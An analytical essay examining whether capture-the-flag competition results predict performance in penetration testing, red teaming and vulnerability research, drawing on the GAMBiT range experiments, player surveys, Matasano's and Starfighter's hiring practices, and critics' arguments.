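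Several teams had technical trouble that ordinary contest practice might not prepare people for. One had trained mostly on single machines and felt unprepared to use access to one machine to reach others. Another wished it knew Windows better, because many of its members had concentrated on Linux. A third spent a long time trying to gain greater control of a Linux server before realising this was the wrong route. That persistence might have worked in a Jeopardy contest, because every puzzle there has a solution.

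Even with a client present, the students tended to judge their findings as attackers would. All 18 teams discussed the quality of the flaws they found, but they mostly called a flaw high-quality if it led to more access. Ducoste and colleagues explain that professional standards also cover how serious a risk the flaw poses to the organisation and how much it would cost to fix. A team could therefore take over every machine and still give the client poor advice about what to fix first.

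CPTC resembles professional penetration testing more closely than an ordinary CTF does, so research on hiring tests suggests that its results should better predict performance in that work. Ducoste and colleagues' interviews can't confirm this, because they relied on teams' own accounts, and the study did not analyse the technical logs or include a professional group for comparison. Ducoste and colleagues also found no sign in the interviews of one industry standard, the way testers generate attacks, but suggest that they may not have asked the right questions. CPTC also lasts only three days, while a professional would often take five to ten for such a test.

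### Overlap with each job

Competition tasks overlap most with professional work in vulnerability research. Contest players practise understanding unfamiliar code and turning flaws into working exploits, both of which are central to the job. For an employer, good results on hard reverse engineering and exploitation puzzles are therefore more informative than a high total score. These results don't show whether a candidate can choose a target and keep searching when there may be nothing to find, so the employer will also need other evidence, such as flaws the candidate has already found in real software.

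Competition tasks overlap moderately with penetration testing, though the extent depends on the type of test. A web tester will recognise some of the flaws from contests but will spend much of the week checking authorisation. Jeopardy results are a weak guide to how well someone will test internal networks, and experience with labs that imitate a corporate network is more relevant. For either type of test, an employer can ask for a sample report, which takes little effort and shows how well the candidate writes reports, the largest gap between competitions and the job.

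The overlap with red teaming is smaller. Red teamers need to break in, but they also have to deceive people, avoid detection and coordinate with colleagues for a month or more. Attack-defence contests give some practice in working as a team against live opponents, though the opponents expect an attack and the contest usually ends within a day.

State operators, the people who carry out the intrusions, probably do the work that overlaps least with contests. This is an inference from red teaming, which looks most similar from the outside, because Happe and Cito interviewed only people who hack legally. Operators need the same stealth as red teamers, often for longer. The developers who write their exploits do work much closer to vulnerability research, so an agency could have good reason to recruit developers from contests but much less reason to recruit operators there.

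## Experiments that test skill and then observe an intrusion

Comparing tasks can only suggest how well contest players would do at offensive work. A direct test would be to score people in a contest and then watch them try to break into a network. Few organisations would allow this on their real systems, so researchers use a *cyber range*, a simulated network for training or testing attackers and defenders.

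The nearest thing to a direct test is a set of experiments called GAMBiT (Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats). IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, funded the experiments to learn whether defenders can slow attackers by exploiting common errors in human reasoning. The team needed participants who could hack, so it gave applicants a skills test, and their scores can be compared with how far they later got into a network.

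### The skills test and the simulated network

Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, describe three rounds of the experiment, which ran from July 2024 to March 2025. They recruited for the second and third rounds together. Most of the people who were interested never reached the network:

| Stage | Round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
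| Expressed interest | 96 | 238 | 334 |
| Completed a screening questionnaire | 83 | 186 | 269 |
| Passed the questionnaire | 56 | 147 | 203 |
| Took the skills test | 45 | 103 | 148 |
| Passed the skills test | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Had a date for the exercise | 25 | 64 | 89 |
| Finished the exercise | 19 | 42 | 61 |

The skills test was a custom CTF called "Cedar Bunny", according to *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026), a Virginia Tech paper on how the project chose its participants. The team put the higher scorers in an Expert division and the others who passed in an Open division. Because the project built its own test, it could choose tasks that suited the coming exercise. A placing in a public CTF would probably predict performance in the exercise less well, since a player may have earned it with a team and partly by solving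 cryptography puzzles.

The exercise itself took up two eight-hour days. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, explain that each participant attacked a separate copy of the same company network, starting from a machine already loaded with hacking tools. Simulated employees browsed the web and exchanged emails and files in the background. The participants had to get into the network, extend their access, find valuable data and copy it out. Every four hours they received new objectives, such as getting hold of finance records. (This account of the data lists 20 people in the third round, while the main paper lists 22.)

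Thirteen of the network's 38 machines formed the only complete route from the entry point to the most protected targets. In the first and third rounds, the team planted traps along this route. For example, one machine early in the route had several accounts with names ending in "-adm" that belonged to the administrators' group, but the machine's settings had removed their administrator privileges. An attacker who trusted the names, rather than checking what the accounts could do, might waste a lot of time. The 20 people in the second round were the control group and attacked the same network without traps.

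### How well the test predicted progress

Beltz and colleagues scored each person's progress from 1, the entry point, to 12, the deepest targets. The Expert division got further than the Open division. A Mann-Whitney test, which puts everyone in order and checks whether one group tends to come higher, gave p = 0.0424. If the two divisions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

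However, most participants never got past rank 2, a single Linux machine near the start of the route, although all of them had passed the skills test, a CTF designed to screen people for this exercise.

Beltz and colleagues don't give an effect size for the difference between the divisions, but the p-value allows a rough estimate. If all 61 people were in the comparison and the test was two-sided, the p-value corresponds to a z-score of about 2.03. Dividing that by the square root of 61 gives a correlation of about 0.26. If the divisions were similar in size, a randomly chosen Expert would get further than a randomly chosen Open participant about 65% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

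The Virginia Tech study provides a better figure because it used people's actual scores instead of sorting them into two groups. It found a correlation of 0.344 between skills test scores and progress (Spearman's ρ, which compares people's rank order on the two measures). The two estimates are consistent, since splitting scores into a top and bottom half typically lowers a correlation by about a fifth, which would turn 0.344 into about 0.27. But they don't confirm each other, because they come from the same experiments.

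The correlation of 0.344 is also imprecise, because the sample had only 61 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.55, so the data are consistent with either a weak relationship or a fairly strong one.

### The CTF compared with a professional certificate

The Virginia Tech study also compared the CTF with the OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional), a qualification that candidates earn by breaking into machines and writing a report. The OSCP is closer to the job than most CTFs, mainly because it includes a report, but it is much shorter than the job. SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025) describes the exam as about 24 hours of practical work followed by about 24 hours for the report. In a real engagement, each phase typically takes several weeks.

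People with an OSCP got further into the network than people without one (p = 0.002). The same rough calculation gives a correlation of about 0.4, slightly higher than for the CTF. This doesn't show that the certificate is the better predictor, because the project had already rejected the people with the lowest CTF scores. That narrowed the range of CTF scores directly and probably affected the certificate much less. People with an OSCP may also have more work experience, so the exam may not explain all of their advantage.

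The researchers first predicted progress from the OSCP certificate alone. Adding the CTF score explained another 5.2% of the variation. In a sample of 61, adding random numbers would explain about 1.5% more on average, so the real gain may be smaller. OSCP holders also scored higher on the CTF, so the two measures overlap.

For an employer, then, a good CTF score adds little to the application of someone who already has an OSCP, but it could reveal a capable candidate who has never taken the exam. The researchers recommend choosing participants for hacking studies in a similar way, using certificates as a quick check and a skills test to find able people who don't have one.

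### Why the real relationship could be stronger or weaker

The correlation would probably have been higher if the project had let everyone attack the network. It turned away the 48 lowest scorers of the 148 people who took the skills test. If scores followed a bell curve and people dropped out later for unrelated reasons, the standard correction for range restriction would raise the correlation from 0.344 to about 0.47. The higher figure is more relevant to an employer that uses a CTF to filter out weak applicants, but it depends on guesses about people who never attacked the network.

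The researchers' measure of progress may also have hidden differences in skill. Two people who got stuck on the second machine received the same rank, even if one had nearly got through and the other had no idea what to do. Because most of the group ranked 1 or 2, the ranks mainly separate the minority who got through from everyone else.

The traps could have made the Experts' advantage look larger or smaller than it was. Control participants had a higher median rank than either group that faced traps (p = 0.0495). If the control group had a larger share of Experts, some of the Experts' advantage came from an easier network, whereas if it had a smaller share, the traps hid part of the advantage. Comparing Experts and Open participants within each round would solve this problem, but the groups would be very small.

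Beltz and colleagues designed the experiments partly to test whether the divisions would differ, which makes the result more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. According to IARPA's notes on the data, they also predicted that Experts would stay on the attack path for longer. The evidence is less clear on the related measure of where people aimed their commands. The control group aimed 68% of its commands at the 13 machines on that path, compared with 50% for the third-round group that faced traps. The size of this gap depended on the division, but Beltz and colleagues don't report that Experts did better overall.

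Chance could also distort the results of an experiment this small. If the true correlation were 0.25, a study of 61 people would get a statistically significant result only about half the time. An observed correlation must be at least 0.25 to be significant, so if the true correlation is lower, any significant result will exaggerate it.

An analyst could check several of these points without a new experiment. According to IARPA, the published data include skills test scores for participants in all three rounds, so the analyst could compare scores with progress while allowing for the traps, prior qualifications and recruitment round. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* also describes another exercise from the same research programme, in which undergraduates and experts who had passed a skills test spent two to six hours on a CTF. Data from that exercise could show whether one hacking test predicts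 another, but not whether either predicts professional skill.

### What the attackers did

The participants' task was to steal data, but few seem to have reached that stage. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) studied 33 people from the second and third rounds. They used a language model to sort alerts from intrusion detection software into 11 types of attack technique. Reconnaissance made up 71% of the 1,964 instances they counted. The alerts suggested that 13 people had moved between machines, 3 had copied data out and 1 had set up a lasting foothold. The software probably missed some quieter activity, but the pattern is consistent with most people stopping at rank 2. GAMBiT is therefore mainly evidence about the early stages of an intrusion.

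Kim and colleagues found no significant link between a person's division and their use of techniques. They suggest that among already skilled people, habits of reasoning may influence the choice of technique more than training or experience does. Their analysis can't really support that comparison, because they tested whether reasoning habits went with particular techniques, but for division they tested only whether Experts used more techniques overall. Experts might also need fewer attempts to succeed, so a count of attempts is a poor measure of skill.

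In their 2019 Tularosa study, an earlier experiment on professional red teamers, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues argued that CTFs aren't sufficient for measuring human attackers. Kim and colleagues cite them for the view that research centred on skill in CTFs gives too little weight to attackers' mental states. A contest score could still predict how far someone gets without measuring how they reason, but some of what it leaves out would matter at work. For example, the fake administrator accounts in GAMBiT tested whether people check an assumption before acting on it, while in many CTFs a wrong guess carries no penalty.

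*Understanding Cybersecurity Skill Levels Through Psychological Measures* (Oh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified the five questionnaire items, on decision-making and personality, that best predicted the 61 participants' scores on the skills test. The study then sorted participants into three groups by their answers to those items, and the groups' test scores differed significantly.

This is weak evidence for using a questionnaire. Oh and colleagues chose those five questions because they predicted the scores, so groups based on them were likely to differ in the same sample. The questions still need to be tested on new people. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between Experts and Open participants on any of the four complete scales they examined. Oh and colleagues call their study exploratory and suggest repeating it with a broader sample that includes professional red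 teamers.

### Asking hackers who is good

An even easier method is to ask people how skilled they are, or to ask their colleagues. Le Blanc and Freeman (2016) tried both in *Investigating the Relationship between Need for Cognition and Skill in Ethical Hackers*. They interviewed 14 security researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers specialised in offensive work and had an average of 11 years' technical experience.

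The participants rated themselves from 1 to 10 on seven skills. On average they gave themselves 6.9 for scripting, 6.5 for reverse engineering and 5.1 for penetration testing, but only 3.9 for social engineering and 3.5 for cryptography. For each skill, they also named the most skilled person they worked with and the most skilled person in the field. Le Blanc and Freeman then counted how often the participants had named one another. One person received 16 mentions and six received none.

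People's self-ratings did not correlate significantly with how often their peers named them. The two could still be related, because with 14 people a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, even at the researchers' lenient threshold. The count of mentions was also crude, since a colleague whom everyone considered second best would score zero, the same as one whom everyone considered incompetent. People may also have named whoever was best known.

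The study is still a reason for caution when comparing contest scores with professional skill, because measuring skill by self-ratings might lead to a different conclusion than measuring it by colleagues' opinions. This matters particularly for CTF players, since a contest win could raise their confidence and reputation without making them better at the job. GAMBiT avoids this problem because it recorded how far people got.

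### From a simulated network to a job

GAMBiT is closer to an internal network test than to any other assignment that offensive professionals take on, because participants had to explore the network, find weaknesses and decide where to go next. But professionals spend seven to ten days on such a test, while GAMBiT participants had two days and knew that the organisers had prepared the network for them to attack.

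Like a contest score, the ranking gave no credit for thoroughness. Examining many of the 25 machines off the main route didn't improve a participant's rank, and the notes and hourly reports that participants wrote didn't affect it. Because the notes are part of the published data, researchers could ask experienced testers to grade them without knowing who wrote them, then check whether people with high CTF scores also explained their work well.

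The experiments' biggest omission for red teaming is that they didn't score stealth. The simulated network recorded alerts, but a participant who set off hundreds of them and reached rank 8 would still beat one who reached rank 5 unnoticed. Participants also worked alone, unlike red teamers. An intelligence agency would have the same concerns about using these results to choose operators. The experiments are even less relevant to vulnerability research, because participants attacked a network built to be vulnerable.

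I expect the correlation between CTF scores and job performance to be lower than the 0.344 found in the Virginia Tech study. That study compared one artificial hacking task with another, and people who are comfortable with such tasks may do well at both. The average for work-sample tests is similar, at 0.33, but it comes from studies that compared test scores with performance at work.

How much lower depends on how well progress through a simulated network predicts job performance, which none of these studies measured. If those two correlated at 0.5, and the CTF predicted job performance only because it predicted progress through the network, the CTF's correlation with job performance would be 0.344 × 0.5, or about 0.17. It could be higher if the CTF also captures a useful skill that the network exercise missed, such as writing exploits. The two correlations alone are mathematically compatible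 with any correlation between CTF scores and job performance from about −0.64 to 0.98.

GAMBiT should therefore make an employer more confident that CTF skill helps people get through a network, but only slightly more confident that it makes them good at the job. It is most useful to a company that hires for internal network tests and gives candidates an individual, practical CTF.

### A study that would settle the question

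A convincing study would start with job applicants instead of existing staff. Every applicant would attempt the same contest tasks alone and receive separate scores for web security, exploitation, network attacks and other categories. The researchers would keep the scores secret while employers hired as usual, so that the scores couldn't influence hiring decisions or managers' ratings. They would also record interview ratings, qualifications and work history to find out whether the contest scores add anything to what employers already know.

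The researchers would need to follow the people hired for at least a year and measure performance differently in each job. They could give all the penetration testers the same realistic system, with flaws that the researchers know about, and count how many serious ones each person finds. Experienced testers could grade the reports without knowing who wrote them. The study might need to follow vulnerability researchers for two years or more, and its measure should give more weight to serious flaws they find in well-defended software. For red teamers, the researchers could combine colleagues' ratings with records of whether defenders noticed the person's actions. In all three jobs, at least two supervisors could also rate each person.

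To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25, the study would need about 123 people in each job. It would need about 340 to estimate the correlation to within 0.1 either way. To show that contest scores improve on other information, it would need about 210 people if all the measures together explained 20% of the variation in performance and contest scores accounted for 3 percentage points of that.

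Few security companies hire that many offensive specialists in a year, so several would have to pool their results and agree on common measures. A large public employer such as the US military might be able to do it alone. It could add a short CTF to HumRRO's knowledge test for applicants it is considering for cyber work. Only some of them would take offensive jobs, and their results at work would probably be secret, but the military could publish the correlation between CTF scores and job performance.

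## What competitors report and how employers hire

Employers can't wait for such a study before filling a vacancy, so they rely on their own experience with contest players. The players also have views on what they gained from competing.

### Surveys of past players

*Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks*, by Wee, Bashir and Memon, describes a 2016 survey of people who had played in CSAW, New York University's annual CTF. The 195 respondents with usable answers were 24 years old on average, and 88 of them worked in cybersecurity. They rated their confidence at 20 security tasks. Some were offensive, such as writing exploits and carrying out penetration tests, and others were routine, such as backing up data. Respondents also looked up and reported their own contest scores.

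The survey measured general confidence and self-esteem as well. People with security jobs also answered questions about job satisfaction and how well they fitted in with their employer. These are the correlations:

| | Confidence at security tasks | General confidence | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest score | 0.24 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Fit with employer | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

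Players who felt confident at security tasks tended to score a little higher and, if they worked in security, to be happier in their jobs. The survey didn't measure job performance, and testers can enjoy their work without being good at it, so these results don't show that high scorers do better work.

The figures don't show a close link between contest scores and job satisfaction. If confidence at security tasks were the only connection between the two, their correlation would be 0.24 × 0.32, or about 0.08. General confidence correlates just as strongly with satisfaction but has almost no relationship with contest scores. People who feel capable of most things may simply be happier at work, whatever their hacking skill.

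Wee and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong link between people's confidence in their abilities and their performance at work. But good performance also makes people confident, and a single survey can't show which came first. Self-ratings are also a doubtful measure of skill, as Le Blanc and Freeman's small study suggested.

The CSAW players were generally positive about contests. On a five-point agreement scale, they gave an average of 4.3 to the statement that the skills they had learned were useful, and 3.6 to the statement that contests had been a major factor in their career decisions. But they had volunteered to answer in return for a $10 gift card, and Wee and colleagues warn that people who disliked the contest probably stayed away. The players could also have meant that the skills were useful for the next contest rather than at work.

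Contests may be better at attracting promising people than at ranking them. Wee and colleagues summarise a survey of 588 past CSAW players, published by Bashir and colleagues in 2015, which found that players were typically confident, investigative and open to new experiences. The most confident and investigative players were also more likely to say they were going into cybersecurity. A study of another contest, the National Cyber League, found that competing increased the interest of people who already had security skills. A recruiter at a contest will therefore meet many suitable candidates, but these surveys don't show whether the winner is a better choice than someone halfway down the scoreboard.

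### The UK Cyber Team

Organisers who report on their own programmes also tend to measure how participants felt. SANS's *Re-Establishing the UK on the Global Cyber Stage* covers the UK Cyber Team, a programme for people aged 18 to 25 that ran from 2024 to 2026. SANS, which sells security training, delivered the programme with the UK government's science and technology department.

The programme received 1,310 applications. A 24-hour online CTF drew 467 players, 199 people competed in a live final, and the organisers picked 30 for the national team. Finalists rated the event 4.6 out of 5, and 90% of the first-round players who answered a survey said they would take part again. SANS doesn't say how many of them went on to security jobs. In its profile of one team member, SANS mentions sponsors and career advice, but not a job.

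Employment figures would be hard to interpret without a comparison group. Of the 30 people chosen, 93% had already played in CTFs, so many of them might have gone into security without the programme.

The organisers chose the team using both contest scores and the judgements of 27 assessors from 24 organisations. At the final, the assessors watched the players work in teams and judged their communication, leadership and decisions under pressure. If SANS contacted the 199 finalists in a few years, it could check whether the scores or the assessors' judgements better predicted how they did at work. The finalists who weren't selected could also serve as a comparison group for measuring the effect of the team's training.

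### Contest results on a CV

The simplest way to use a contest in hiring is to look for it on a candidate's CV. Vector 35, a small software company, lists CTF experience among the things its perfect candidates will have. Debono writes in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that the team at OtterSec, a security firm, would not exist without CTFs. The firm has committed $100,000 to keeping contests competitive now that players use AI. Both companies are enthusiastic about contests, and Vector 35 says it wants gaming and security competitions to merge, so its preference for players may partly reflect taste.

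A competition result on a CV requires no work from the employer, but the employer didn't choose the tasks and can't see who on the team solved them. AI makes the result even harder to interpret, and Kabir (2026) argues in *The CTF scene is dead* that AI has made recruiting by CTF performance less meaningful. An interviewer can recover some of the missing information by asking the candidate to explain one hard solution in detail, including the approaches that failed.

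### Matasano's contests

An employer that runs its own contest can choose tasks that suit the job. Matasano Security, an American consultancy that attacked clients' software to find flaws, did this with two contests. Thomas Ptacek, who co-created Cryptopals, says it consists of seven sets of eight challenges, each based on a real flaw in cryptography. He calls Microcorruption, which Matasano launched with the payments company Square in January 2014, "a hiring CTF".

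Matasano needed a new source of candidates because it couldn't outbid its rivals. *Hiring at Scale* (McKenzie, 2015) says that in 2010 the company had about 20 engineers and had promised clients more work than its staff could do. Google was then hiring security staff heavily after Chinese hackers broke into its systems. When Matasano offered one candidate $120,000 a year, Google's recruiter reportedly made a first offer of $360,000. Matasano therefore looked for capable people whose CVs would not interest Google. McKenzie says it grew to about 50 engineers within about a year of working out how to find them.

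Hackaday's *Microcorruption Embedded CTF* (2014) describes the second contest, in which players attacked a fictional electronic lock that ran real machine code. They used a debugger to step through the program and inspect its memory. In the launch post, *Capture The Flag*, Quigley, Square's head of information security, encouraged people with any programming background to try it and invited those who wanted to do such work for a living to get in touch.

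In *Announcing Starfighter* (2015), Patrick McKenzie, a web programmer who later went into business with two of Matasano's staff, gives an example of what a solved level can reveal. The level, called Hanoi, was worth 25 points. The lock's program copied his input into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrote the address to which the program would return after finishing its current function. He replaced that address with the location of code he had written, which the program then ran. He hadn't used assembly language, the human-readable form of machine code, for 12 years, and he needed a book, online tutorials and hours of failed attempts to solve the level.

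An employer who saw that result would learn that McKenzie could teach himself a difficult subject and keep going, which matters in offensive work. The employer couldn't learn this from the points alone, since an expert might have finished the same level in minutes. Ptacek adds that the level was one of the easier ones.

NCC Group, which bought Matasano, has kept the contest going. Its *Check out our new Microcorruption challenges!* (2022) announced levels built around types of flaw that the company's hardware testers had found in real products. The flaws are realistic, but finding them is much easier than it would be at work because players don't have to connect any equipment or take apart a large system.

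Other employers copied the idea, some only briefly. Microsoft's *Try something new* (2013) announced the BlueHat Challenge, a series of puzzles inspired by Cryptopals. The prizes were items for players' Xbox characters. By August 2014 the company had put the challenge on hold without giving a reason.

It is hard to say how much the contests contributed to Matasano's growth. McKenzie credits Cryptopals in his talk, but in a Product Hunt comment, he says Microcorruption solved the problem of finding enough talented candidates. Matasano also changed the rest of its hiring process, so either contest could have mattered less than he thought.

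### The take-home test

The contests brought people to Matasano, but the company chose among them mainly with work-sample tests. Ptacek, who ran its recruiting, explains the method in *The Hiring Post* (2015). Candidates first had a 30-to-45-minute phone call with a director, who explained every stage. Those new to security received a study guide and about $80 of books, and could continue whenever they felt ready.

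In one test, candidates attacked a small electronic trading system that Matasano had written in a couple of hundred lines of code, using a message format it had invented. No existing hacking tool could read that format, so candidates had to work it out and write their own tools to find the flaws. They worked at home, in their own time and with technical support. Matasano scored everyone's work against the same guide.

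The test resembled a CTF because Matasano had built the target for people to break. It was closer to the firm's work than most contests because candidates had to investigate an unfamiliar application, and it allowed a fairer comparison because everyone got the same task and was marked the same way. Ptacek says it predicted better than any interview the company had done. Matasano relied almost completely on its tests, and he reports that nobody it hired this way had resigned or been fired by the time he left.

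He also describes a new recruit called Alex, whose CV showed no sign of unusual ability. Ptacek passed his team a paper on an attack that recovers a secret signing key from thousands of digital signatures when the random numbers used to make them are slightly predictable. He didn't expect anyone to carry it out. Two days later Alex had a working version, even though each trial run took four to six hours.

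Alex's case shows that a practical test can find an excellent hacker whom an employer would otherwise have missed. One case can't show how often this happens, and Ptacek gives no figures comparing test scores with later performance. Staff retention is a poor measure of performance, because people may stay for the pay or the company, and a manager may keep someone who is merely adequate.

His advice to "kill tests that don't predict" is also less rigorous than it sounds. Matasano dropped a test in which candidates wrote a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program large amounts of unusual input to make it crash, because the staff almost never learned anything from reading the code. That is a sensible reason to drop a test, but it doesn't show that people who did well on it did badly at work.

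Ptacek later designed a different test for Latacora, a company he co-founded to run security for start-ups. He describes it as a short penetration test. Candidates get login details for an application running on Amazon's cloud service and return a list of the vulnerabilities in the application and its network. Unlike in a CTF, there is no flag to find, so candidates have to decide when to stop looking. He thought it better than Matasano's tests, though Latacora was still adjusting the later stages when he wrote.

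### Starfighter

*The Hiring Post* appeared on 6 March 2015. Three days later, Thomas Ptacek, Erin Ptacek and McKenzie announced Starfighter, a company that would run contests and introduce the best players to employers. Thomas Ptacek's claims for work-sample tests were therefore also good advertising for his new business.

Starfighter would let anyone play for free. Its founders would study how the strongest players had solved each level, talk to those who wanted a new job, and introduce them directly to senior managers. An employer would pay only if it hired someone. McKenzie put the usual recruiter's fee at about $25,000.

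McKenzie told employers that the science was settled in favour of work-sample tests, which reflected the research of the time, though Sackett and colleagues have since revised it. McKenzie also told them that Starfighter would "erase all doubts" about a candidate's ability. That was never plausible, because even the old validity coefficient of 0.54 would leave about 71% of the variation in job performance unexplained.

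The first game, Stockfighter, came out in December 2015 and was more a programming contest than a hacking contest. Players wrote programs to trade on a simulated stock exchange. On the last level, they had to identify the one insider trader among 100 automated traders. McKenzie (2016), in *Kalzumeus Software Year in Review 2016*, says that almost 100 people succeeded, including an 18-year-old with no professional experience and a systems administrator who had never held an engineering job. A mathematician found the insider trader with four statistical methods, and another player drew 100 graphs and picked the one that looked odd.

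Both answers were right, but an employer would learn very different things from them. The statistical solution shows mathematical skill, and the graphs show skill at spotting shortcuts. Both would get the same score on a scoreboard, so it mattered that McKenzie read every submission.

Starfighter started its recruiting business in January 2016, and by September the founders had closed the company and McKenzie had taken a job elsewhere. He says only that the technical side succeeded and the business side didn't get going in time. Its closure is poor evidence against hiring through contests, because a recruiter with excellent candidates can still fail if employers are slow to sign contracts. The company isn't evidence in favour either, because McKenzie doesn't report how the people it placed performed.

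### The case for hiring players

People who favour contests often stress motivation. Yan Borboën, a partner at the accountancy firm PwC in Switzerland, calls the CTF an extraordinary place to train and show one's motivation. PwC sponsors a Swiss contest to find recruits. Players choose to spend weekends on puzzles they may not solve, so those who do it regularly probably like the work, or at least its more exciting parts. Kabir, who played for teams near the top of the world rankings, says contests taught him how to learn. The DEF CON organisers at The Order of the Overflow argue that CTFs now cover the whole of the previously unclear path from complete beginner to professional.

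Contests also reward technical depth over self-presentation. Ptacek argues that interviewers favour confident people, some of whom speak expertly about programming but can't do it. Alex was visibly shaking at his interview. Solving a hard exploitation puzzle takes technical skill, however nervous or confident the candidate is.

Employers usually worry that candidates who practise for a test will get scores that overstate their ability. McKenzie argued that anyone who practised for Starfighter's games would have to learn the skills employers wanted. His argument is persuasive for games like Microcorruption, where players learn how programs use memory, but less so for puzzles that depend on guessing what their author had in mind.

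### The case for preferring experienced testers

Ilia Kolochenko argues the opposite in an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing. According to Information Security Buzz, which published the same article in October 2015, he founded High-Tech Bridge, a penetration testing consultancy. A firm like his benefits if clients believe experienced testers are hard to replace, but he also describes problems he has seen himself.

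Kolochenko says that in many penetration tests, CTF players used a single flaw to take over the system and then stopped looking. They filled the report with source code and copied databases to prove they had got in, and didn't mention simple flaws elsewhere that let an attacker send commands to a database. They thought capturing everything on the server would impress the client. But a client who fixed only the reported flaw would still be open to attack through the others.

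He also recalls several players who treated a test as a game without limits and attacked systems outside the agreed scope. They gained full control, and their clients were about to sue. Clients often exclude a system for a good reason. For example, they may already know it is weak and plan to replace it, so they don't want to pay to have it tested.

Kolochenko therefore prefers an experienced penetration tester to a CTF champion. But he would count CTF experience as an advantage between otherwise equal candidates, because it develops exploitation skills and can bring a fresh perspective.

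Kolochenko's examples show that contest skill isn't enough for the job, but not that players make worse recruits than other beginners, who might also stop at the first way in or misunderstand the scope. An employer can teach a new tester to respect the scope and have a senior colleague review the first few reports. If that works, the faults he describes are a reason to supervise players closely at first rather than to reject them.

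He also thinks the two activities need opposite mindsets, and that someone in the mindset for one will struggle with the other. A contest player looks for hints about the puzzle author's logic, while a tester has to understand the client's business. Happe and Cito's interviewees found instead that skills carried over in both directions. Both views could be right if technical knowledge carries over but habits about when to stop don't.

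Kolochenko supports his case with a 2015 survey by ISACA, a professional association that sells certificates in IT auditing and security, in which 72% of respondents said that the biggest skills gap among security professionals was the ability to understand the business. But the figure is for security professionals in general, so it doesn't show that contest players understand business less well than their colleagues.

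### Who has time to compete

A third group of critics worries about fairness. A student can make time for a weekend contest much more easily than a parent or someone with two jobs can, and regular practice takes far more time than the contest itself. An employer that looks for CTF results may be selecting partly for free time.

In *Work Sample Tests*, Jacob Kaplan-Moss sees a trade-off between how well a hiring test predicts performance and how many people can reasonably take it. He recommends tests that take less than three hours, which candidates can do whenever they like. For jobs such as penetration testing, he uses simulated lab environments. A Jeopardy contest of 24 to 48 hours is at least eight times as long as his limit.

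Starfighter's founders thought contests would make hiring fairer. McKenzie pointed out that employers already exclude capable people by filtering CVs for universities and keywords. A free contest is open to a systems administrator whom no engineering manager would interview. Whether contests make hiring fairer overall depends on what they replace. They may help people without degrees who have time to compete, but do little for those who don't have time.

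In the UK Cyber Team competition, women made up 22% of entrants and 20% of finalists. People from minority ethnic backgrounds made up 47% of applicants, 36% of finalists and 27% of the final team. SANS says that diversity "was maintained" as the competition progressed, which fits the figures for women but not those for people from minority ethnic backgrounds. The drop in the minority ethnic share between applicants and finalists is too large to put down to chance. It could reflect differences in free time, earlier training or the share of applicants who actually competed, but the published figures don't show which.

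An employer can reduce the problem by making a contest one of several ways to be considered for a job. Microcorruption has no closing date, so a player can spend an hour a week on it. A short take-home test, open to people who have never entered a contest, would help more.

### How far to trust employers' experience

Ptacek and Kolochenko disagree less than they seem to. Suppose that contest scores correlate at 0.25 with job performance, and an employer hires 30 people from the top 10% of scorers. About 20 would do better than the average applicant, and about 10 would do worse. One manager could truthfully describe several brilliant recruits with unimpressive CVs, and another several champions who disappointed their clients. An outsider couldn't tell from either manager's stories whether the correlation was 0.1 or 0.4.

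Employers also see job performance only from the people they hired. Ptacek doesn't know how many good hackers failed his trading-system test, and Kolochenko can't know how the champions he passed over would have performed. A pattern among staff can differ sharply from the pattern among applicants, as in the earlier example of contest skill and thoroughness.

Their testimony is more useful on narrower points. Ptacek's experience is good evidence that a practical test can find some very able people whom CVs miss. Kolochenko's is good evidence that a strong attacker may write a poor report or ignore the agreed scope. An employer can act on both by inviting contest players to apply, then giving every candidate a short test that requires them to stay within a set scope and write a report.

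An employer who adopts such a test could also learn whether it works. Ptacek advises giving it to every candidate, including those the company is already certain it wants. The company would hire those people whatever their score, so it would hire some low scorers and could later see how well they did the job.

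## Careers of competition champions in research and industry

Employers' recollections are hard to check, but some contest players have gone on to do professional work that outsiders can judge. Their careers show that contest players can go on to do excellent work, but not how many do, because conferences and journalists seek out people who have succeeded. Finalists who became mediocre testers or left security are unlikely to give talks about their careers.

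A career is also useful evidence only if something besides contest results shows that the person is skilled. A job title isn't enough, because the employer may have hired the person for those results. For vulnerability researchers, a convenient measure is success at Pwn2Own, where people attack real products such as browsers, phones and mail servers. The security company Trend Micro runs it through its Zero Day Initiative, which buys unknown flaws and reports them to manufacturers.

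The Pwn2Own contest is much closer to a researcher's job than a CTF is. The organisers don't plant flaws, and entrants do their research beforehand, sometimes for months, then have a limited time to show that their exploit works. Whoever scores the most points becomes "Master of Pwn". According to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own*, entrants at the 2023 Toronto event revealed 58 previously unknown flaws and won $1,038,500.

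### Players who became leading researchers

Cheng-Da Tsai, better known as Orange Tsai, has the most impressive record in both competitions and professional work. He works for DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security firm. HITB GSEC's *Orange Tsai*, a conference biography, describes him as captain of HITCON, a CTF team that came second in the DEF CON finals of 2014 and 2017. Black Hat's *Orange Tsai* adds that he was Master of Pwn in 2021 and 2022, and won the Pwnie Award, a security industry prize, for best server-side bug in 2019 and 2021. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that Tsai combined three flaws in May to take full control of Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server, and won $200,000. According to the same report, the attack earned 20 of the 50.5 points with which DEVCORE won the event, and the runner-up scored 25 in total.

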